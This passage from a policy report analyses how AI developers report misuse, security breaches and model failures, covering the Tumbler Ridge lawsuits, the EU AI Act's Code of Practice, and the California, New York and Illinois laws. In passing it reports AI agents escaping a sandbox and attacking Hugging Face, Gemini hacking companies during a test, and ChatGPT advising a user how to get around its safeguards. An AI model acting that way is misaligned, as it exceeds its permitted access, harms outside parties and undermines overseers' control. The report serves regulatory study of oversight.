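The plaintiffs also mention an incident in which OpenAI locked down its offices and told San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. The circumstances were different, so this is weak evidence of a double standard. But OpenAI evidently knew how to reach its local police, whereas after the shooting it had to ask British Columbia officials for help contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It had a similar problem in the Medicare case, when it emailed a general public inbox in Australia.

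OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Victims and families filed seven in April 2026, and students, school staff and other witnesses filed 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The provincial government filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants the court to make OpenAI repay public money spent after the shooting and change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

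OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The company argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun laws.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing users' communications, but had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. The ruling addresses only OpenAI's argument, and other courts could still apply the law to chatbots.

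### From a flagged chat to a police referral

OpenAI described its monitoring in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April. It has four main stages:

1. Software scans conversations and users' behaviour for signs of a violation. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, and tools that match files against known harmful ones.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
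3. Investigators examine the more serious cases and rate the risk against set criteria, with advice from mental-health experts in difficult ones.
4. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The second stage may be a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

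The threshold at the fourth stage matters most for Tumbler Ridge. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported in 2025, before the shooting, that OpenAI had also published a standard based on imminent danger. Read literally, such a standard would exclude most attacks still eight months away. The April description adds that the criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, weapon or date of a planned attack. This flexibility may be why OpenAI would now report the same chats, but outsiders can't check because the company has not published the detailed criteria.

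A low threshold also leads to more reports about harmless people. Suppose a million people discuss violence with a chatbot in three months, and 20 of them are planning an attack. If reviewers correctly identify 90% of the planners and wrongly suspect one in a thousand of the others, they will send the police the names of 18 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless people will be novelists, and others will be frightened people describing what somebody else might do. Machado also warns that automatic systems can be biased. Some programs for detecting hate speech disproportionately flag African American English as offensive, and threat detection could have similar faults.

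Developers can respond to dangerous users without calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Parents can act on weaker evidence than police need, though some will ignore the warning and others may be in danger themselves.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) found that the company's post did not break the number down by outcome or place and gave no figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the revised criteria changed OpenAI's behaviour.

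A regulator could also learn little about the system's accuracy from the total. To judge the system, it would need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many the staff read, how many they banned, and what the police found after each referral. The hardest number to obtain is how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company could estimate part of that number by asking a separate team to review a random sample of dismissed cases.

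OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on this work in early 2027 and to update it every six months. No law requires the report, so OpenAI will choose what to include. But it already publishes separate counts for other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and 146 other requests for the content of conversations or files.

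OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in those six months. US law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material they find to that organisation. Assessing a threat takes more judgment than matching a known abusive image, which software can do with little doubt, so the gap between 126,597 and about 200 does not mean that OpenAI ignores violence. But the child-safety system shows that a company can report users in large numbers through a specialised channel.

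### A duty to report and a duty to search

US law allows AI companies to warn the police in an emergency but does not clearly require them to. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains why lawmakers would have to write such a duty carefully. Preventing misuse means monitoring individual users, whereas much other AI oversight can examine the developer and its models. The commentary does not compare merged and separate reporting regimes, but its legal points are the best argument for giving misuse reports their own channel.

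The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not stop a private company from searching its own service. If a law ordered the company to search, a court might treat the company as a government agent, and a defendant could challenge the evidence it found.

The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search for it. Courts have upheld it for that reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

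The drawback is that a company can avoid reporting by not looking at what its users do. As de Mello Barreto points out, Meta reports abuse material on public Facebook pages but cannot read encrypted WhatsApp messages. An AI company could similarly avoid seeing conversations by running its model on the user's device, or perhaps eventually by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

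Lawsuits can create the same incentive even without a reporting duty. 정 argues that a company that reads dangerous conversations may carry more liability than one that never looked, since a court can ask what it did with the knowledge. If OpenAI loses the Tumbler Ridge cases because its staff saw the warning signs, other developers may respond by reporting more or by monitoring less. Legislators could discourage them from monitoring less by protecting companies that follow a sound review process, even when those companies misjudge a particular case.

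### Bank records and private chats

Suspicious activity reports are the obvious precedent for a law that makes companies watch their customers. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974. According to de Mello Barreto, the court relied on three features of the law: the government needed legal process to see a bank's records, the duties covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records were clearly connected to fighting crime.

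Two years later, the court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. On that reasoning, a chatbot conversation would have no more protection than a bank transfer.

But a bank record might show that someone paid a clinic, while a conversation might contain their diagnosis, their fears and what they have not told their family. Courts have started to recognise such differences in other digital data. A federal appeals court gave stronger protection to emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Lower courts applying *Carpenter* ask how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid handing them over.

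Chats are clearly revealing, and a heavy user's history can cover years of private life. The last question offers the weakest support for protection because people still choose to type each message, though that may change as employers and software companies build AI into ordinary tools. The constitutional question is open, but a law that made developers scan and store every conversation would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge than the bank rules were.

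de Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that could help. A law could limit automatic scanning to a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and forbid companies to send the government conversations that the software has not flagged. It could also stop police from using what they receive to prosecute minor offences. Under these limits, though, the software might never look for a planned school shooting. Legislators who wanted to include such attacks would have to accept a wider search.

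These rules would make little sense for reports about models. If an agent escapes a test environment inside a laboratory, there may be no user privacy to protect, and officials can reasonably ask for all the logs. A single rule for reports about users and models would protect the developer's test records too much or people's conversations too little.

### Canada's bill

Canada has no binding AI law. Its government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill covers large chatbots as well as social media and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it.

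Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill would not require the company to report the user to the police, but it would require companies to publish plans that explain their policies and give statistics. The new commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*.

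The bill also does not impose a general duty to search for harmful content, as Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes. Canada has its own constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists among the rights the bill affects.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary in the Epoch Times, argues instead that unclear duties and large penalties would push companies to do more than the law requires. That worry is reasonable, because the administrative penalties reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Banks facing large fines may file reports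 just to protect themselves, and a chatbot company could hand over its users' names for the same reason.

By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, the government will have to write detailed regulations before much of it can work.

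### Evidence that a separate channel could lose

The Tumbler Ridge chats also show why it would be a mistake to separate safety oversight from misuse oversight entirely. Besides blaming OpenAI for not calling the police, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. Judge Corley called the chatbot's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue". The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, the same chats contain evidence of both a dangerous user and a serious fault in the model.

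A reviewer whose only task is to decide whether to call the police might not tell the engineers about the fault. The next dangerous user would then get the same advice. Police are also unlikely to notice the fault, because they are looking for a suspect.

Security staff may need the log too. Suppose an intruder takes over a nurse's account and uses it to plan an attack. A misuse team that sees only the messages could send the police to the nurse's house. The security team might know that the login came from an unfamiliar device in another country, which would make the nurse an unlikely suspect. The simplest remedy, as with fraud and anti-money-laundering teams in banks, is to let each team look up what the other knows about the same account.

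The privacy argument therefore applies more strongly to reports filed with the government than to information shared inside the company. Developers already hold the conversations, so letting a few trained people from each team work on one restricted case file adds some risk but gives the state nothing new. Sending the whole file to a government office that also handles model failures and break-ins would give many more officials access to private conversations they do not need.

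### What developers could share without names

| Recipient | Useful information | Need for the user's identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police | The threat, the user's location and the relevant messages | Yes |
| Officials who oversee model safety | The model's version, the kind of request, its answer and the safeguard that failed | No |
| Security officials | How an intruder took over the account and which other accounts show the same signs | Usually not |
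| Other developers | A way to recognise a banned user who moves to their service | Yes, or a coded substitute |

A developer could send the police a report naming the user and send the safety regulator a short technical report about the same event. Both could carry the same random case number, so that an investigator with a warrant could connect them later. The technical report could state how long the review took, whether the user had returned after a ban, and whether the company had called the police. A regulator that received such reports about every serious case could check, without learning who the users were, whether a company applied its threshold consistently.

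Warning other developers is harder. De Mello Barreto argues for a central reporting system partly because a banned user can move to another company's model. Developers could exchange coded versions of phone numbers or email addresses, but ordinary coding protects them poorly because a company could code every possible phone number in the same way and look for matches. A shared list would also spread one company's mistake to the others, so users would need a way to find out that they were on it and to appeal.

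Removing a name does not always conceal someone's identity. A report about an 18-year-old with a homemade weapon part in a small northern town might let anyone living nearby work out who it was. In unusual cases, the developer would also have to leave out the place and the age, and give the safety regulator a description of the model's mistake instead of the conversation.

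## The European Union's single rulebook for safety and security

The European Union's AI Act holds developers of the most capable models responsible for model failures, break-ins and dangerous uses under one set of rules. Developers answer to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until August 2026 (Soares, 2026).

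The rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

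### Four duties and a voluntary code

The central provision is short. The text, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives these developers four duties:

- Evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
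- Protect the models and the buildings and machines that hold them with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that explains how to comply with Article 55. The Code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they are obeying the law.

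OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. It must still meet the four duties if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has not accepted the Code's deadlines. The European Commission expects developers that have not signed to report how they intend to comply.

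### Where each risk appears

Every developer that signs the chapter has to assess four dangers. One is loss of control, the main form of safety risk, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Two are forms of misuse, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with large cyberattacks. The last is the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which is misuse if someone told the model to do it and a safety failure if no one did.

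The Code treats the theft of model weights as one way these dangers could arise, so developers can strengthen their defences in stages as their models become more capable. They do not have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

This is a good reason to have one office assess both a model's abilities and the security around it. A separate cybersecurity agency would need another body's test results to judge how strong the defences should be.

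At a minimum, developers must plan for an outside group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A hostile government could spend much more, and the Code leaves developers to decide whether they expect such an attacker. They must also plan for insiders, which under the Code can include AI models. Its list of defences includes background checks for employees and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for models. OpenAI's agents left a sandbox before they attacked Hugging Face, so the event raises questions under both the security and the safety rules.

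Developers describe all of this in one document, the Model Report, which they give the AI Office by the time they release a model. It covers the test results, the safeguards, the security measures and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Developers generally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

The Code also addresses a problem seen in banks, where one manager can end up checking their own work. One way to comply is to assign the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive could still favour one kind of risk over another, because the Code requires only that staff and money be "appropriate".

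### What counts as serious, and how soon to report it

The Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes, which Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, lists as follows:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
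- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event that leads to none of these is an ordinary incident. The Act does not require ordinary incidents to be reported, as the European Commission (2025) confirmed in draft guidance.

Article 55 sets no number of days. The Code does, and it adds cybersecurity breaches to the list.

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
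| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of doing so.

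The Code gives a developer twice as long to report a death as a security breach. It doesn't explain the difference, but the reason may be that a breach can still be spreading, while it can take days to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The deadlines depend on the harm, so a developer does not have to settle the cause before it reports. This is especially useful when model weights turn up on an unknown server, because the Code uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", whether an intruder copied the weights or the model moved them itself, and the deadline is five days either way. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and the developer's response. The root cause can follow later, and the developer records what it does not yet know. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European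 Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Under the Code, a first report on the Hugging Face break-in was due by 24 July, five days after OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents. OpenAI had found the takeover of an internal service on 5 July. If that was also a serious breach, and OpenAI already suspected its agents, a report on it was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

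The five-day limit also applies when someone other than the developer runs the test. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public. Under the Code, the limit depends only on when Google learned that its model was involved.

The reporting rules cover misuse less thoroughly than the testing rules do. A developer that bans a user who seems to be planning an attack does not have to tell the AI Office, because nobody has yet suffered harm. A European law identical to the Code would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. After a killing, the developer would have ten days to report if it reasonably suspected that its model had contributed. Its report would eventually have to include the inputs that led to the harmful answers, which could include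 a user's private messages. The Code lets developers remove information where other EU laws require it, but it does not explain how to redact a long conversation.

Developers don't have to report near misses separately. A developer must include related near misses when it reports a serious incident, and it may have to update its Model Report if a near miss undermines the case that the model is safe. The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss months later, or only after a similar event has done harm.

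### A theft that has not hurt anyone yet

The most important criticism of these rules is that the outcomes listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident don't include cybersecurity breaches. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and keeps them on a private server for six months. The Code requires a report within five days, but it also provides that the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. The developer could argue that no serious incident has occurred because nobody has died and no power station has stopped.

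The Commission could reply that stealing weights is itself serious harm to the developer's property. That argument is reasonable, but it makes a public warning depend on the developer's commercial loss. It would also be harder to apply when an agent enters an outsider's computer, looks around and leaves without damaging anything.

The European Commission's non-binding guidance is that cybersecurity breaches count. A developer would still be taking a risk by ignoring it, because the Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a case could take years to reach it.

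OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows how unclear it is which incidents must be reported. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the event probably fell below the Act's threshold, since a few posts on an abandoned site hardly amount to serious harm to property. OpenAI has said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour by models.

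The wiki report may have been a defensive filing, but such filings matter much less here than in banking. FinCEN receives millions of reports a year, whereas the Code's drafters expected these rules to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The AI Office could probably read a few dozen unnecessary reports from them. Lawmakers could therefore safely add unauthorised access and the theft of weights to the definition, which would end the argument over how much authority the Commission's guidelines have.

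### The amendment of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, after the European Parliament voted in June on the European Commission's proposal to simplify the AI rules. The amendment did not change the definition of a serious incident, which still had the same four outcomes when Hennis described it in September.

The amendment postponed a second set of reporting duties, which apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These providers will have to report serious incidents to a national market-surveillance authority, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Hennis reports that the duties for many of these systems now start on 2 December 2027. Frontier developers' duties were already in force and continued.

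Once both sets of duties apply, even the AI Act will have two reporting channels. If a hiring program built on a frontier model systematically rejected disabled applicants, the program's provider would report to a national authority, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office. The Commission has drafted guidance on the first report, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft does not cover the second, which would fall under Article 55.

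### One stolen model, four laws

The AI Act also leaves the EU's older laws on data and cybersecurity in place. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model, some customers' chat logs and the code-signing keys for its desktop app. An attacker can use such keys to pass off a malicious update as genuine. The developer may have to file four initial reports.

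| Law | Condition | Recipient | Latest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 Directive | The developer provides a covered service, such as cloud computing, and the attack significantly affects it | National cybersecurity team | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products | The attack severely affects the security of the app | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
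| GDPR | The stolen logs put people at risk | Data-protection authority | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| AI Act, as the Code applies it | The theft of the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Saturday |

The theft of the weights could be by far the most dangerous part of this event, yet the AI Office may hear of it last. The national cybersecurity team would know about the intruder four days earlier, but it might not know what the stolen model can do. The AI Office would have the Model Report, which includes the results of tests on weapons and hacking. If the model could help people make a biological weapon, health and security officials would want to know on Tuesday.

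A developer could telephone the AI Office on Monday without waiting for the deadline, but lawmakers should not rely on this, because a company in the middle of a break-in will deal with the most urgent legal deadline first. Lawmakers could instead require a short early warning to the AI Office within 24 hours and leave the fuller report until Saturday. The planned single entry point could carry that warning if lawmakers added the AI Act to it.

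The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would avoid some duplicate reporting. According to the accounting and consulting network RSM, companies that already report under a law such as NIS2 would report under the AI Act only if there was harm to fundamental rights. Copying this exception into Article 55 would be a mistake because, although it would spare developers a second report, the AI Office might never learn of a theft of model weights.

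### New powers and a small staff

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to fix a problem. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

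The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that developers can also be fined for giving incomplete information or refusing to correct a problem, which gives the office some power over a company that leaves embarrassing details out of an incident report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a further regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission chooses outside experts, gets access to models and conducts cases that may end in a fine.

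Staff and users who think a developer is breaking the rules can now tell the Commission in confidence, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Code's drafters had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. Such a channel could be valuable when staff know of a problem weeks before any outsider, as they did with OpenAI's early warnings.

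Staffing is a more serious problem. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web reported that the unit that would use those powers had 36 people. When the drafters finished the Code in 2025, they wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

If the rules cover 5 to 15 developers, a staff of 36 provides between two and seven people per developer. That is roughly the size of the FSA team that supervised RBS before it failed, and the AI Office's staff also have work beyond supervising individual companies. Their workload could also grow quickly. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

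They also noticed that the office was drifting towards urgent work. They wrote that its staff constantly had deadlines to meet, so it was "nobody's job" to study where frontier AI was heading, and recommended a separate unit for this. The two-day and five-day reports could make the problem worse, because they will interrupt the slow work of reading Model Reports and checking whether a developer's tests were good.

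Some of the cybersecurity expertise is outside the AI Office. The Commission department that contains the AI Office has its own cybersecurity unit, and ENISA advises it. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Merging the legal duties has therefore not put all the specialists in one team, and the AI Office will need help from other units to judge a complicated break-in.

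### The first investigation

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is the first real test of whether one office can handle a mixed event. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave some details on 9 October. According to Constantin, the security questions include whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. An American agency might classify this under control incidents, but the AI Office treats it as part of security.

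On the same day, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the European Commission records. Besides advising, the panel can vote by simple majority to issue an alert about a model, which lets the Commission demand information, run evaluations and request changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These alerts give the AI Office a second source of warnings that does not depend on developers' reports.

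The AI Office also had less reason than California's officials to treat the Hugging Face break-in as a cybersecurity matter outside its AI law. Article 55 covers the cybersecurity of the model itself, so the office can investigate how OpenAI contained its agents even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. This power is the clearest benefit of the merger so far. It is too early to tell whether the office will use it well, since the requests are a first step. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI rules, points out that they are not public findings.

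OpenAI and Anthropic may still be able to challenge the AI Office's authority over tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion could cover OpenAI's internal research model, which it never planned to release. It is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling when it took part in the same tests. If a court accepted the distinction, the office might have authority over only some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though the agents shared a message board and worked together.

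## California, New York and Illinois: one definition for several kinds of incident

Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers break-ins that hurt nobody. Laws in three American states leave less doubt, because they cover very few break-ins. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York finished its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. All three laws require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", a single term that covers some safety failures, some security breaches and some misuse. However, each state has chosen a different kind of office to receive the reports.

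### Four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same list.

| Incident | Kind of risk | Harm required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changing or removal of them | Security | Death or bodily injury |
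| A "catastrophic risk" that comes true | Misuse or safety | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Safety | Death or bodily injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke it | Safety | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

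A catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. It can evade the control of its developer or user, which is a safety failure. It can also act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is misuse if a criminal started the model and left it to run, and a safety failure if nobody told it to act.

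Misuse therefore counts only if the harm is very large. If a customer follows a model's expert advice to make a poison gas and injures 40 people, the developer doesn't have to report it. If a thief did the same with stolen weights, the developer would have to report even one injury. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify as reportable misuse either, since far fewer than 50 people died and a gun is not one of the listed weapons.

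Because of the rule on human oversight, a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in losses seems to fall outside the definition if a hacker directs the model step by step, but would count if the hacker left the model to work alone. That distinction is sensible in a rule about runaway models but makes little sense in a rule about misuse, since the victims lose the same amount either way.

### A stolen model that has hurt nobody

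The state laws differ most from the EU's Code of Practice on the theft of weights. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting a theft, while the state laws don't require a report until somebody is injured and the developer finds out. If the thief keeps the copy on a private server for six months before using it, officials lose six months in which they could have looked for the thief or prepared hospitals and other likely targets.

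A developer could not easily reach the $1 billion threshold instead. The laws count intangible property, and a leading model might well be worth more than $1 billion. But the loss must result from something the model did, and a model that has only been copied to a server has not done anything. A fall in the developer's share price does not count.

SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. This definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it does not change what the company must report. An engineer whose job is to guard the weights could tell the state's attorney general about such a theft if the engineer had good reason to think it created a substantial danger of catastrophe, but the company would not have to report it.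 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this arrangement for putting the responsibility on a poorly defined group of employees instead of on the developer.

Legislators could fix this by making any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights reportable, with or without an injury.

### How the threshold became so high

In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers behind it were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed it. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* cites a local newspaper's finding that SB 1047 would have required developers to report all incidents, whereas SB 53 requires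 reports only for physical harm. That is nearly right, but deception by a model can also count under SB 53 without any harm. At least one change during drafting made SB 53 stricter. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that one draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, twice the final number.

The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrow scope because it bases rules on demonstrated risks and leaves developers room to experiment. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the Hugging Face break-in demonstrated that agents can attack outside companies without instruction. California's officials placed the break-in below the threshold, but by the foundation's own test of demonstrated risk, the definition could now include such attacks.

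### Who receives the reports

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, counted as in New York |
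| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |
| Start of reporting | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois Act sets a 2028 start date only for publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor, not for incident reporting. Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise describes two stages, with most provisions starting in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that incident reporting starts in 2028.

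The reporting duty covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The penalties in the table apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with a frontier model and little income would have to report an incident, but the attorney general could not seek these penalties if it failed to.

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its warning centre has staff on duty at all hours to alert every level of government, according to a background paper by the California State Senate (2023). It should therefore handle a 24-hour warning well, but it is less suited to spending months investigating why a model deceived its monitors. Such deception is the only kind of incident it would hear about before anyone was hurt.

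The reporting portal is on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so cybersecurity staff may be the first to read a report. They would be good at investigating a theft of weights, but under the present definition they will seldom receive a report of one.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, including their work on money laundering and cybersecurity, and already requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. State officials said that putting the AI office there builds on the department's existing role, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The department's staff are used to examining a company year after year and comparing its written procedures with what it does, so they may notice a developer that ignores its own safety framework even if no incident has occurred. There is a risk that they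 could also bring habits from anti-money-laundering work, where banks file too many reports to protect themselves and complete paperwork can matter more than useful information.

A banking crisis could also draw the department's attention away from AI, much as work on mis-selling took up the time of the FSA team that supervised RBS. New York's AI office has some protection against this because large developers must pay its running costs. Illinois also charges developers for the cost of running its law, but California's SB 53 creates no such fee. The fees in New York and Illinois should make it harder for legislators to cut the offices' funding after a few quiet years.

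Illinois comes closest of the three states to merging reporting with enforcement, because its emergency agency shares each report with the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. A developer's lawyers will know that their first account of an incident will reach a possible opponent in court, so they will probably keep it short. In New York the office must consider whether to pass a report to the attorney general, and in California Cal OES may do so. Developers in those states can be slightly more candid, but not much, because they can't count on a report staying with the agency that received it.

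### One injury and its reports

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has slipped out of its control, taken over a pump at a water plant in Texas and injured a worker. The agent is still running. New York's law applies to any model that operates even partly in the state, and the other two do not limit incident reports to injuries inside their borders. The developer must therefore send:

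- an urgent warning to a suitable authority, perhaps the Texas police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday
- a report to the New York office by 9 a.m. on Thursday
- a report to the Illinois agency and attorney general by the same time
- a report to Cal OES by Tuesday 16 March.

That makes five recipients and four or five submissions, depending on whether Illinois creates one form for its two recipients. The developer also has to decide for itself whom to warn on the first day, a decision OpenAI had trouble with in Australia and Canada.

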